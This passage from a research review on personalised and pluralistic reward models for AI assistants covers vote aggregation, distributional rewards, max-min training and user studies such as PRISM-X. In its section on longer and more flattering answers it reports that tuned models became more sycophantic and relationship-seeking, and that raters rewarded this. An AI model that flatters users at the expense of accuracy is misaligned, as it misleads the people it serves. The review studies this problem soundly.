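| B: budgeting advice | 3 for 90% of people, 1 for the rest | 2.8 | 65% |
| C: a list of lenders | 2 for everyone | 2 | 25% |

A beats each alternative 60% of the time. B beats A only 40% of the time but beats C 90% of the time, so B has the higher average win rate and the pooled model ranks it first, even though A has more than twice the average benefit and most people prefer it to either alternative. The votes don't record that A beats B by 7 points for the people it helps, while B beats C by only 1. The result also depends on C, since A would win if the raters had compared only A and B.

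Borda count can also reward dishonest voting. Suppose some of the raters who want the grant information falsely claim to prefer C to B. If they make up just over a tenth of all raters, B's win rate falls below 60% and A takes first place.

Collecting more comparisons cannot recover the average benefit. Suppose half of the raters prefer one answer and half prefer another. The first answer is better on average if its supporters gain 3 points from it and its opponents lose 1, but worse if its supporters gain 1 and its opponents lose 3. The comparisons split 50/50 in both cases. A developer who collects scores instead can estimate the average, provided that one person's 4 out of 5 means the same as another's.

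Borda count is not always the worse rule. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that it gives less weight to extreme benefits, and an assistant that catered to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. The two rules rank answers in the same order if people's scores vary in the same way, and independently, for every answer.

### Predicting a spread of scores

A distributional reward model predicts how people's scores for an answer vary. In the simplest version from Siththaranjan and colleagues, the scores for each answer follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and

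P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. A second version gives a probability to each of ten evenly spaced scores, so the curve can take other shapes.

The researchers tested both versions on comparisons that Anthropic had collected under two criteria, helpfulness and harmlessness. They had GPT-3.5 relabel half of the data under the opposite criterion, so that the request no longer revealed which criterion applied. They then measured

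r² = variance of the means across answers / (that variance + average variance within answers)

The bell-curve version had an r² of 0.89 on helpfulness data and 0.77 on harmlessness data, but only 0.53 on a mixture of the two. A developer can therefore treat a low r² as a sign that something missing from the input affects the labels, although the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness here was probably stronger than most natural ones.

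The spread can also make an assistant more cautious. One test used prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful help, each paired with a safe reply and a harmful one. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful reply higher 25.1% of the time. With the ten-score model, ranking replies by average score raised that rate to 32.1%, while ranking them by the score at the bottom 1% of each reply's distribution lowered it to 13.4%. Accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons was 66.2%, two points below the ordinary model's.

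Forced choices are a weak source of information about the spread. If two answers have the same mean, the formula gives 50% for any value of σ. Zhang and colleagues, whose study of split votes supplied the earlier table of causes, therefore also use the labels for ties and for slight and significant preferences. Their model treats the difference between the two scores as

r_A − r_B ~ Normal(mean μ_A − μ_B, variance σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B)

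A score difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference for A, and anything larger as a significant preference for A, with the same cut-offs in reverse for B. Training brings the predicted share of each label close to the actual share. The correlation ρ reflects that a rater tends to give similar answers similar scores. During training, ρ equals the share of raters who called the pair a tie, multiplied by a constant between 0 and 1.

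Suppose the means are equal and ρ is zero. If both standard deviations are 0.3, the model predicts 76% ties and almost no significant preferences. If both are 1, it predicts 28% ties and 29% significant preferences, half in each direction. A forced choice would split the vote evenly in both cases.

### How well the spread identifies split pairs

To flag a split pair, Zhang and colleagues compute

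|μ_A − μ_B| − λ(σ_A + σ_B)

and treat low values as a sign of disagreement. They tune λ on separate examples. They also trained a classifier on HelpSteer2 that predicts what share of raters would give an answer each score from 1 to 5. It flags answers by multiplying the predicted shares of 1s and 5s.

The table gives each model's accuracy at predicting individual choices and its AUROC for finding pairs with strongly opposed raters. AUROC is the probability that the model ranks such a pair as more divisive than one of the other pairs, so 0.5 is chance.

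| Model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 0.663 | 0.458 | 0.683 | 0.482 |
| Bell curve, forced-choice training | 0.533 | 0.549 | 0.574 | 0.573 |
| Bell curve, trained on ties and strengths | 0.664 | 0.615 | 0.684 | 0.582 |
| Classifier of 1–5 scores | not tested | not tested | 0.659 | 0.648 |

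The extra labels help models detect disagreement. The bell-curve model trained on them predicts choices as well as the Bradley-Terry model and is better at finding split pairs, for which the Bradley-Terry model's confident scores were no use. The classifier finds split pairs better still, but its accuracy is about two points lower.

However, an AUROC of 0.615 is low for an automatic trigger. Raters are strongly split on about 11% of MultiPref pairs. If the flag's values are normally distributed with equal variance for these pairs and the rest, flagging the fifth of all pairs scored as most divisive would catch about a third of the strongly split ones, and only about 17% of the flagged pairs would be strongly split. The flag is more useful for choosing which requests to send to several raters than for deciding when to interrupt a user.

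### Newer estimates of the spread

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) prove in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that forced choices cannot determine the scale of a bell-curve model. Doubling every mean and standard deviation doesn't change any predicted votes, so a σ of 2 in one model may mean the same as a σ of 1 in another. The fixed cut-offs for ties and significant preferences remove this problem, but many datasets lack those labels.

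Fang and colleagues instead add two labels for each answer: whether it reaches a lower threshold t₁, and whether it reaches a higher one t₂. If z₁ and z₂ are the values at which Φ equals the two shares of positive labels, then

σ = (t₂ − t₁) / (z₁ − z₂)

μ = t₁ + σz₁

Suppose the thresholds are 0 for "acceptable" and 1 for "good". If 84% of people find an answer acceptable and 50% find it good, μ and σ are both about 1. If 69% find another answer acceptable and 50% find it good, μ is still 1 but σ is 2, so the second answer is more divisive.

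Fang and colleagues report consistent improvements over other methods on MultiPref, HelpSteer2 and two further datasets, but they derive the two labels by applying thresholds to a single score for each answer, often from another reward model or an AI judge. Such labels don't show how people differ, so part of the learned spread may only reflect how hard that score is to predict. A developer who wants to measure human disagreement would need threshold labels from several people.

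A bell curve also has only one peak. If half of the raters give the technical explanation of Schrodinger's cat a 3 and half give it a 0, the curve peaks at 1.5, a score that nobody gave. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by generating scores the way image generators produce pictures. The model starts with random noise and removes it in steps, guided by the request and answer, until a score remains. Repeating this many times produces a collection of scores that can have several peaks. In a check against repeated human ratings, the peaks became more distinct as disagreement grew.

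When the training data contain only choices, Wang and colleagues give the chosen answer an artificial score a fixed distance above the rejected answer's. A middling answer that beats weak rivals and loses to strong ones gets both high and low targets, so it could have two peaks even if all the raters agreed.

It remains difficult to predict how much people will disagree. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) found that predicted variance rose with the actual variance of people's ratings but clustered in the middle of the range, so models were poor at distinguishing moderate from high disagreement. Some models that predicted the full distribution of ratings ranked items better than models that predicted the variance directly. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) similarly fine-tunes AI judges to predict the distribution of human preferences instead of a single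 verdict.

Separate score distributions for two answers don't show whether the same people like both. Suppose each answer gets a 3 from half the raters and a 0 from the other half. If the scores are independent, a quarter of the raters like both answers and a quarter like neither. If the raters form two opposed camps, each rater likes exactly one answer, so an assistant that gives both will satisfy everyone.

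A set of complete reward functions keeps this information, because each function scores every answer from one point of view. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) chooses the set so that the share of functions preferring an answer matches the share of raters who do. It proves that the number of functions needed depends on the acceptable error, not the number of raters.

### A wide spread does not reveal its cause

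A developer can't use any of these models to determine whether raters disagreed because they interpreted the prompt differently or because they wanted different things from the response. Two people who interpret "football" differently produce the same wide spread of scores as two people who want different amounts of detail.

The classifier flags requests for different reasons. Zhang and colleagues ran it on WildBench, a benchmark of real requests to AI models, and averaged its estimate of divisiveness over five models' answers to each request. Among the 50 most divisive requests, 42% involved disagreement over whether to comply or refuse, and 16% were underspecified. A developer who asked a clarifying question after every flag would often ask about a request that was already clear.

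The developer can decide what a flag should trigger by using the restated-request test on similar requests. Suppose that the model predicts a wide spread for an explanation of photosynthesis:

- If specifying the audience removed most of the persistent disagreement about other science explanations, the assistant should ask who the explanation is for or give a hedged answer.
- If raters still disagreed after the request specified the audience, the assistant should use the person's known preferences. For a new user, it can ask once how much detail they usually like and save the reply.
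- If the raters mostly contradicted themselves, the developer should ignore the flag and collect better labels.

An AI judge may not be neutral between clarifying questions and hedged answers. Zhang and colleagues had an AI judge score replies to underspecified requests, and replies that covered several readings averaged 8.48 out of 10, compared with 6.94 for clarifying questions. Like a rater in an ordinary comparison, the judge never saw the answer that a question might have led to.

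### Training for the worst-served group

If the assistant has to treat all new users alike, the developer can still change whose benefit the training maximises. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, train for the group that the assistant currently serves worst:

maximise over assistants: min over groups g of (average reward for group g) − β × (drift from the starting model)

The method needs to know which comparisons came from the same rater, but it needs no information about the eventual user. It works as follows:

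1. Start with one reward model for each group, and assign each rater to the model that best predicts their choices.
2. Retrain each model on its own raters' comparisons, and repeat both steps until the groups settle.
3. Find the group with the lowest average reward under the current assistant.
4. Update the assistant to raise that group's reward, then return to the third step.

Chakraborty and colleagues tested max-min training using GPT-4 to simulate the raters. In their first test, which had two groups with different preferences, the max-min model's answers beat the starting model's 57.5% of the time for the first group and 60.0% for the second. Training on pooled data in which the first group outnumbered the second by ten to one gave 55.1% and 45.1%. Across three such tests, the larger group's result under max-min training was at most about one percentage point below its result under any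 pooled version.

That drop would probably be larger in general. Each test used only 50 requests, so a win rate has a standard error of about seven percentage points. The max-min reward models also learned from groups of equal size, so a fairer comparison is pooled training on equal groups, which gave win rates of 56.0% and 52.0% in the first test.

The larger group loses more when preferences really conflict. Suppose that 90% of users want the technical explanation of the cat and 10% want the plain one. With the earlier scores of 3 for a user's favourite, 2 for the mixed answer and 0 for the other, always giving the technical answer averages 2.7, but the smaller group gets 0. Max-min training produces the mixed answer, which gives everyone 2. Each user in the larger group loses one point, each user in the smaller group gains two, and the average falls by 0.7. The result would be the same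 if the smaller group were 1% of users, so a small cluster of careless raters could have as much influence as everyone else.

The method also has to compare scores between groups, but preference comparisons don't put those scores on a common scale. Adding 5 to every score in one group's reward model leaves its predicted preferences unchanged but can change which group appears worst off. One remedy is to measure each group's gain over the starting model's answers, although this still assumes that a one-point gain means the same for both groups.

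Max-min training gives the least protection to the smallest groups, which need it most. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) tested the method with a majority that wanted positive reviews and a minority that wanted concise ones. The minority had to make up about 20% of the raters before it reached some form of parity. The paper proposes learning features that the groups share, so that a small group's reward model can use everyone's data.

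Always training for the worst-off group may not serve that group best. *APPA* (2026) compared this approach with weights that adapt during training, using survey questions that people in different countries answer differently. Training for the worst-off group often made results at least as equal between countries as training on the groups' average reward, but the worst-served country consistently did better under the adaptive weights.

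A developer can also choose a compromise between average benefit and max-min. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, describe a family of measures that includes both:

W = (average of benefit^(1−a))^(1/(1−a))

At a = 0, W is the average benefit, and as a grows, W approaches the benefit of the worst-off person. In the 90/10 example, W is higher for the technical answer when a is below about 0.74 and higher for the mixed answer above that. The formula makes the trade-off explicit, but the developer still has to justify the value of a.

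### Several views, one chosen view or matching proportions

Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three aims that people often group under "pluralism". An Overton-pluralistic answer covers all the reasonable views on a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions the public considers acceptable. A steerable model adopts a view the user or developer specifies. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would.

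When the user is unknown, the Overton approach produces a hedged answer. This suits questions such as whether to become a vegetarian, where the user may want to consider several positions. However, someone has to decide which positions are reasonable, and giving them equal space can make a poorly supported claim look credible. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to write such answers, whereas an earlier system needed a separate model to merge the views of several others.

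Steering requires a choice from the user or information about them, so it suits differences in taste once the assistant has asked. Steering with a broad label such as a nationality can produce a stereotype, and *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that a change in the output doesn't show that the new output represents the requested view faithfully.

Matching proportions is usually a poor way to answer one person. Suppose 70% of users want the technical answer and 30% want the plain one. An assistant that chooses between them at random in those proportions will match a user's preference 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), while one that always gives the technical answer will match it 70% of the time. Matching proportions matters more when a researcher uses a model to simulate a population or test a survey.

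Ordinary preference training can make a model worse at matching the distribution of opinions in a population. Sorensen and colleagues compared models' answers to opinion questions with those of people in the United States, using a distance that is 0 when the proportions choosing each answer match. With preference training, the distance rose from 0.43 to 0.56 for Llama 2 7B and from 0.36 to 0.52 for Gemma 7B.

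## Testing whether a repair changes what users get

Most of the evidence so far comes from recorded votes and simulated users. A reward model can predict past votes well, and a simulated user can reply helpfully to a clarifying question, without any real person getting a better answer.

A user-conditioned reward model should predict a person's choices better than a pooled model does. Its scores should then change what the assistant writes, and the person should prefer the new answers without knowing which system wrote them. A clarifying question should improve the final answer enough to justify the effort of replying. Common tests stop too early to show whether the answers improve. Accuracy tests for reward models end before the assistant writes anything, and tests of clarifying questions often end before the user replies.

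### Accurate reward models can be poor guides

*The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (Rezk, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared six personalised methods with pooled reward models. Four of them, LoRe, PReF, VPL and P-DPO, were described earlier. The fifth, PAL, treats each user as a mixture of a few typical preferences, and the sixth gives each user a small network of their own. The researchers tested how well the methods adapted to 139 new users from PRISM and 31 from TL;DR, a set of comparisons between summaries.

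Rezk and colleagues used the reward models to steer a shared assistant as it wrote. At each step, the assistant takes its most likely next word fragments and picks the one with the highest value of

log(probability under the assistant) + λ × reward

where λ sets the strength of the steering. The researchers then measured how often this combined score, added up over a whole answer, was higher for the answer the user had chosen. This guided accuracy can differ from the reward model's own accuracy, because the reward model now has to score unfinished answers and the assistant's own probabilities also count.

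The table shows both kinds of accuracy as percentages. The guided figures are for the largest assistant tested on each dataset, which has 1.7 billion parameters for TL;DR and 7 billion for PRISM.

| Reward model | TL;DR, alone | TL;DR, guided | PRISM, alone | PRISM, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 73.7 | 60.3 | 77.9 | 64.5 |
| LoRe | 82.6 | 81.0 | 66.0 | 57.6 |
| PAL | 87.0 | cannot steer | 70.7 | cannot steer |
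| One network per user | 76.8 | 55.1 | 52.8 | 58.0 |
| VPL | 68.7 | 60.7 | 68.4 | 63.8 |
| PReF | 65.3 | 49.7 | 74.3 | 59.2 |

On TL;DR, where users differ in one simple matter of style, LoRe and PAL clearly beat the pooled model. But the assistant's guided accuracy without a reward model was 64.6%, and only LoRe improved on it. The separate networks predicted choices better than the pooled model but made the assistant worse.

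On PRISM, every personalised model predicted choices less accurately than the pooled one. The figures for the reward models alone use only one comparison per user, so each has a standard error of about four points. PReF's deficit of 3.6 points could therefore be chance. When Rezk and colleagues used all the available comparisons, the pooled model was still more accurate than PReF, at 64.5% against 62.7%. In the PReF paper's own tests, PReF had beaten a pooled model on PRISM. Rezk and colleagues attribute such conflicts to released code that does not reproduce published results, missing comparisons with pooled models, and inconsistent choices of dataset.

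The two kinds of accuracy were only weakly related. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings match and 0 when they are unrelated, was between 0.08 and 0.31 on TL;DR and between 0.17 and 0.29 on PRISM. These estimates are imprecise because each comparison included only eight reward models, but a developer who picked the most accurate reward model could not be confident that it was also the best guide.

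### Comparing the output with what the user wrote

Guided accuracy still concerns existing answers. To test newly generated answers, Rezk and colleagues built a dataset, Pref-LaMP, from researchers' abstracts and the titles they gave their papers. The assistant writes a title for each abstract, which is then compared with the researcher's own. The main measure, ROUGE-1, scores the overlap in words from 0 to 100.

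A 7-billion-parameter assistant's titles scored 46.0 with either the pooled reward model or LoRe, even though the pooled model was 19 points better at identifying the author's title. They scored 45.5 with no reward model. Pasting eight of the author's most relevant past examples into the prompt raised the score to 48.9, almost 3 points above the best reward-guided method. Retrieved examples also scored higher with a 3-billion-parameter assistant, but reward-guided methods did better with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, perhaps because small assistants can't make much use of examples.

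A popular test would have given a completely different result. It uses the same reward model to steer the assistant and to judge whether the answers improved. By that test, the pooled model's titles beat the unguided assistant's 99.9% of the time. GenARM, another non-personalised method, won 99.8% of the time, even though its titles resembled the authors' slightly less than the unguided ones did. The steering produced titles that the reward model scored highly, but not necessarily ones that the authors would write.

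The case for retrieved examples is weaker outside this task. Here the examples are titles by the same author, so the assistant can copy the style directly, and titles are much shorter than most answers. The pooled model also identified the author's title 85% of the time without knowing who the author was, so the dataset may contain little personal taste. Rezk and colleagues tested reward models by using them to steer small assistants during writing, so a reward model that failed here might still work for fine-tuning. Still, retrieved examples are easy to use, and any personalised reward model should have to outperform them.

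### A benchmark that leaves out the user

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests reward models on 2,830 personal questions from LaMP-QA, which lists what each person wanted the answer to cover. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, wrote one answer that met those criteria and another that avoided them. The reward models had to pick the answer that met the criteria. The highest accuracy in any of the three subject areas was 75.9%, which Gemini 3 Flash reached on lifestyle questions.

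That figure is weak evidence about personalisation, because the models received no information about the user. It measures how well they do using general judgement alone. Human raters also found the rejected answers somewhat worse in general. On questions about society, the rejected answers averaged 4.30 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 4.97 for the chosen answers, so a model could get some pairs right without knowing anything about the person.

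When Ma and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Flash the user's criteria, it was right 98–99% of the time. The model had written the answers to fit those criteria, which simplifies the task, but the result suggests that applying a known preference is much easier than inferring one. Adding the user's past posts to the input made general reward models less accurate. When a separate model turned the posts into likely criteria, accuracy returned to its original level and often exceeded it.

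Ma and colleagues also checked whether reward models that score higher on their benchmark lead to better output. They used six reward models to choose the best of 16 answers and to fine-tune a small assistant, and an AI judge scored the results against each user's criteria. The rank correlation with the benchmark was 0.26 for choosing answers and 0.37 for fine-tuning. Two older benchmarks had weaker correlations, but with only six models, correlations of this size could easily be due to chance. The least accurate of the six models came second in both tests of output.

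### What returning participants preferred

The best evidence about real users comes from Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*. They invited back 530 people, born in 52 countries, who had rated AI models' answers for PRISM about two years earlier. Participants compared four models without knowing which was which:

- a generic model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters
- the same model after tuning on everyone's PRISM ratings
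- the same model after tuning with P-DPO, which gave each participant a learned vector based on their own ratings
- a Llama model with the participant's demographic details, and in some cases a summary of their past preferences, in its prompt.

Each participant completed four trials: one on an open topic, and one each on their values, a controversial subject and their emotional wellbeing. In each trial, they wrote an opening message, saw a response from each of four models and chose a favourite. They then chatted with all four models for at least two minutes before ranking them and rating them from 0 to 100.

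The table shows each model's share of first choices, then its odds of being the first choice and its final rating, both relative to the generic model. Brackets contain 95% intervals, and each share has a margin of about two points.

| Model | First choices | Odds of first choice | Difference in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personally tuned | 31.8% | 1.46 (1.30 to 1.65) | +5.8 (4.5 to 7.1) |
| Tuned on pooled ratings | 28.5% | 1.31 (1.16 to 1.48) | +4.3 (3.0 to 5.7) |
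| Generic | 22.0% | 1 | 0 |
| Personalised by prompt | 17.7% | 0.80 (0.70 to 0.92) | −3.6 (−4.9 to −2.3) |

Pooled tuning therefore produced about three-quarters of the gain in ratings. Individual tuning added 1.46 points out of 100, which was small but still statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests. Its lead in first choices narrowly missed significance after the same correction (p = 0.054). The two tuned models did not differ significantly in how often participants ranked them top after the full conversation.

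Changing tastes probably don't explain the small gain. When Kirk and colleagues showed participants the descriptions of ideal AI behaviour that they had written two years earlier, 92% agreed that these still represented their preferences. Kirk and colleagues suggest that people share many preferences, and that pooled tuning may already adapt to individuals through the topics they raise. For example, the pooled model can learn what people who discuss religion usually want without any information about who is asking.

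Even the 1.46 points may not come from each participant's own vector. P-DPO also changes how the shared model trains, and no participant tried the personally tuned model with someone else's vector. That control would be easy to add, since the vectors already exist. If people like the model just as much with another participant's vector, it has improved without personalising.

Prompts may have done poorly in *PRISM-X*, while retrieved examples succeeded on Pref-LaMP, because the prompts described the person instead of showing the answers they had chosen. Prompts with only demographic details earned an average rating of 52, while those that also included a preference summary earned 59, roughly level with the generic model. Kirk and colleagues note that they did not optimise the prompts and that larger models would probably use them better.

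### Longer and more flattering answers

Length explains much of the difference between the models. First responses averaged 306 characters for the generic model, 355 for the tuned models and 262 for the prompted model. Each extra 100 characters was associated with 1.57 times the odds of being the first choice. At that rate, the tuned models' 49 extra characters would raise their odds by about 25%, which is most of the pooled model's 31% advantage. The prompted model's responses were 44 characters shorter than the generic model's, which would lower its odds by about 18%, most of its 20% deficit.

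When Kirk and colleagues adjusted for response length, the personally tuned model kept a significant lead over the generic one, while the pooled model lost much of its lead. Longer responses can contain more useful content, so the adjustment may remove some real benefit. A cleaner test would have every model write responses of the same length.

Tuning also changed how the models responded to users. An AI grader scored the responses from 1 to 10 on several traits. The two tuned models scored 0.50 points higher than the other two for sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy or independent judgement). They also scored 0.63 points higher for relationship-seeking, such as claiming shared experiences or acting like a friend, and 0.46 points higher for giving specific, tailored content.

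With length and the other traits held constant, ratings were 4.9 points higher for each extra point of specificity, 2.3 points higher for each point of sycophancy and 1.1 points higher for each point of relationship-seeking. If these associations were causal, the tuned models' extra specificity would have raised their ratings by about 2.2 points, and their extra sycophancy and relationship-seeking by about 1.8. Almost half of the combined gain would then come from those last two traits, which Kirk and colleagues warn could harm users in the long run.

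The grader's comparison shows that a developer cannot rely on ratings alone to approve either kind of tuned model. Because it groups the two kinds together, it does not show that personal tuning increases sycophancy more than pooled tuning does. Behaviour is a poor substitute for ratings, since participants said they preferred the model they spoke to first, or wrote the most to, only about 30–39% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

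### How openly people want to be asked

Kirk and colleagues asked participants how acceptable they found six ways of personalising an assistant, in terms of usefulness, control and comfort. Methods that rely on deliberate input from the user averaged 74 out of 100, while methods that infer preferences without it averaged 53.

| Source of information about the user | Average acceptability |
|---|---|
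| Instructions the user wrote | 76 |
| The user's ratings of answers | 73 |
| Full chat history | 64 |
| Demographic details | 61 |
| Psychological characteristics | 50 |
| Physical reactions recorded by camera | 36 |

The last two rows account for much of the gap. Without them, the average for inferred preferences rises to about 62. The participants had also volunteered twice to rate AI answers, so they may be more willing to do so than most users.

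None of the six methods was a clarifying question asked during a conversation. The survey supports letting users state their preferences openly, perhaps once on a settings page, but it does not show how many questions users would tolerate during a task.

### Judges that see half the exchange

Tests of clarifying questions have a different problem. The AI judge that scored these questions well below hedged answers saw only the assistant's first reply. Zhang and colleagues, who ran that test, found the same pattern on WildBench. Its 50 most divisive requests included six underspecified ones where at least one model asked for clarification instead of answering, and the reply that asked lost five of the six comparisons. If each comparison were a coin flip, it would lose at least five about 11% of the time, so the result is weak evidence on its own, but it agrees with the difference in scores.

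Zhang and colleagues tested an AI judge on pairs from MultiPref, and it named a winner in 74% of the pairs where raters had split and 73% of those where they had agreed. An assistant that asks about an ambiguous request can therefore lose to one that happens to guess the judge's preferred reading. Zhang and colleagues recommend removing divisive requests from general benchmarks. This makes the benchmarks fairer but also removes the requests where asking matters most, so a developer needs a separate test for those.

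A test of whether a repair changes what users get should let the user reply to any clarifying question and then compare the final answers, as double-turn scoring does. The results will depend on who supplies the replies.

### What simulated users hide about questions

Developers usually have a language model play the user. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) notes that this is standard practice even when training assistants to ask clarifying questions, despite growing evidence that these simulated users are more predictable and cooperative than people.

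Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared simulated users with real ones on τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark. They had 451 people and 31 simulators play the customer in the same 165 tasks, with the same assistant. On a 0–100 index of similarity to human behaviour and feedback, the best simulator scored 76.0, while different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. More capable models were not reliably better at playing users.

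Simulated customers tended to give all their information at the start and showed little real uncertainty. When the assistant made a mistake, they quietly changed course where a person might have complained. The assistant succeeded more often with simulated customers than with people, and they rated it more generously than people did. GPT-5.1 overestimated the assistant's overall quality by 18% of the rating scale.

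These habits can distort a test of clarifying questions in either direction. If a user explains everything in the first message, there is nothing left to ask about, so questions look unnecessary. A user who always replies clearly makes each question look more useful than it would be in practice, and the two errors may not cancel out. The people in this study were also following written instructions about what they wanted, so real customers may be less sure of what they want than even the human results suggest.

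Zhou and colleagues asked participants to rate the number of questions, the effort of answering them, and whether the task succeeded. A developer testing clarifying questions should collect the same ratings from people, because answering takes a simulator no effort.

Simulated users are no better at standing in for particular people, which is what personalisation requires. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play each *PRISM-X* participant, using that person's demographic details, values and stated preferences. When GPT-4o ranked the four models after reading the participant's own conversations, it picked the participant's favourite 40% of the time. When it ranked them after holding its own conversations, the figure was 32%. Chance would give 25%. Participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time, so human inconsistency leaves much of the shortfall unexplained.

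The order of presentation affected GPT-4o far more than people. After its own conversations, GPT-4o ranked the first model in the list top 45% of the time and the last only 7%, whereas people ranked the model in each position top between 23% and 29% of the time. GPT-4o also flattered the assistant and gave personal information unprompted much more than the participants did. An assistant trained with GPT-4o as its user would rarely have to draw information out of someone who replies in fragments.

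Across all participants, the simulation that held its own conversations still ranked the four models correctly. The one that read the participants' conversations swapped the two tuned models, reversing the small advantage of individual tuning. Simulated users can therefore help a developer reject clearly worse versions early, if the answers appear in random order. They are not reliable enough to decide between models that differ by one or two points, or to show which users benefit.

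GPT-4o is an old model, and newer simulators use specialised training to imitate users. This training does not guarantee a realistic simulator. The four specialised models that Zhou and colleagues tested scored between 46.9 and 67.2 on their index, below most of the general models in their main comparison.

### Testing both repairs on the same people

The studies above test personalisation and clarifying questions on different people and tasks, so their gains cannot be compared. A fair test would give both repairs the same users and the same requests:

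1. Collect preference comparisons from each participant, including some repeats, and wait a few weeks.
2. Have participants bring requests of their own. Before they see any answer, they write down what they want from it, and the assistants never see these notes.
3. Give each request to four assistants: a pooled one that answers directly, the same one with permission to ask, a personalised one that answers directly, and a personalised one with permission to ask.
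4. Let participants reply to any questions. Then show them only the final answers, in random order, and have them choose a favourite and rate each one.
5. For a separate set of requests, give each participant one randomly chosen assistant. Record how long the task takes, how many questions they answer and how often they give up.

The fourth step hides the questions so that participants judge only what they received. The fifth measures the burden of replying under more natural conditions, since few people use four assistants at once. The notes from the second step show whether a question helped someone express what they already wanted or changed their mind.

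All the assistants should share one base model and one length limit. The test also needs three comparison assistants. The first gives hedged answers, to show whether users could get the same benefit without answering a clarifying question. The second has the user's past choices in its prompt, to show whether a personalised reward model is worth building. The third is personalised with another participant's vector, to show whether any gain comes from fitting the individual user.

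The developer can then apply the restated-request test to the same requests and divide them into two groups, those where specifying the reading removed the disagreement and those where the disagreement persisted. If the explanations are right, asking clarifying questions should help mainly with the first group and personalisation mainly with the second. Suppose asking raises ratings by 8 points in the first group and 1 in the second, while personalisation raises them by 1 and 5. If the groups are the same size, asking gains 4.5 points on average and personalisation gains 3, so a developer who looked only at the averages could wrongly conclude that asking everyone is best.

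*PRISM-X* gives a rough idea of how many trials a test needs. With about 2,100 trials, each covering one participant's request to all four models, a difference in ratings had a margin of error of about 1.3 points. At that level of noise, a developer would need about 300 trials for an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point gain, but about 3,300 for a 1.5-point gain. Detecting that a repair's gain is 5 points larger in one group of requests than in the other would take about 1,200 trials in total, split equally between the groups.

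The developer should not rely on ratings alone, since participants in *PRISM-X* rewarded flattery. Someone who doesn't know which assistant wrote each answer should also check the answers for errors and unwarranted agreement. Some participants should keep using their assigned assistant for several weeks and then rate it again, because an assistant that agrees with everything may be more appealing in a two-minute chat than after a month.

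## What personalising costs when the requests were ambiguous

If people disagree because a request was ambiguous, but a developer treats the disagreement as a difference in taste, the user-conditioned reward model will learn what each person happened to mean as if it were what they like. The model then applies this false preference to requests where the person means something else, and the assistant gives the wrong answer without asking what they meant.

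### How a reading becomes a taste

The low-rank model described earlier, with one weight for brevity and one for depth, can illustrate the mistake. Suppose the primary-school teacher starts with the average weights of 0.75 and 1.25, which give a 56% chance that she prefers the plain explanation of Schrodinger's cat. While preparing lessons, she compares three pairs of answers on other topics. With her pupils in mind, she always picks the answer that scores one point higher for brevity and one point lower for depth. The update moves her weights to 1.53 and 0.47, which raises the chance that she prefers the plain explanation to 93%. Ten such choices would raise it to 98%.

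The weights don't record that she was choosing for children. When she asks about the cat a month later for her own physics degree, the model is still 93% confident in the plain answer, though it was close to undecided before it learned anything about her.

She may never find out what went wrong, because the plain explanation is accurate and the assistant never shows her a technical answer to choose instead. If she asks for more detail, the assistant may treat that as a one-off. A method such as VPL, which picks comparisons to reduce its uncertainty about the user, is unlikely to test her liking for depth again once it seems settled. Labelling restated requests would have caught the error before training, because she would have switched answers as soon as the request named an adult reader.

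The teacher at least has a habit for the model to learn. With other users, the model may infer a preference that doesn't exist. Suppose some users picture a child for half of their requests and an undergraduate for the other half. A quarter of them would picture the same reader in all three comparisons by chance. They would look as consistent as the teacher, even though their choices don't predict which reader they will have in mind next time.

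### Accuracy can rise for the wrong reason

A user-conditioned model can beat a pooled one even when everyone has the same taste. Suppose half the users ask for children 70% of the time and for adults the other 30%, while the other half do the reverse. Everyone agrees on the best answer once they know the reader. A pooled model that always gives the same answer is right 50% of the time, while a user-conditioned model can be right at most 70% of the time. The developer sees a gain of 20 percentage points and may conclude that the users have different tastes. An assistant that knew the intended reader would be right every time.

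Suppose a user makes an ambiguous request, meaning one of two readings with probability q and the other with probability 1 − q. If the readings need different answers, a model that sees only the user and the request can be right at most max(q, 1 − q) of the time. The remaining errors look like noise in the user's choices.

The usual test may miss those errors if the teacher's reference set and target set both come from the weeks when she was preparing lessons.

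### How much room there is for personalisation

In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose a way to judge how much a developer could gain by personalising. They take the gap between a pooled model's accuracy and the highest accuracy possible given how consistent each person is. If a pooled model predicts 64% of choices and people are consistent enough for a perfect model to predict 90%, personalising can add at most 26 percentage points.

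The researchers compared eight methods on three datasets. P-SOUPS has simulated users with opposite preferences about expertise, informativeness and style. In Personal-LLM, eight existing reward models serve as the simulated users. TL;DR contains human judgements of summaries, and the researchers used those from the five annotators with the most labels. A pair counts as contested if any user disagrees with the others. The accuracy figures below are for the largest training sets.

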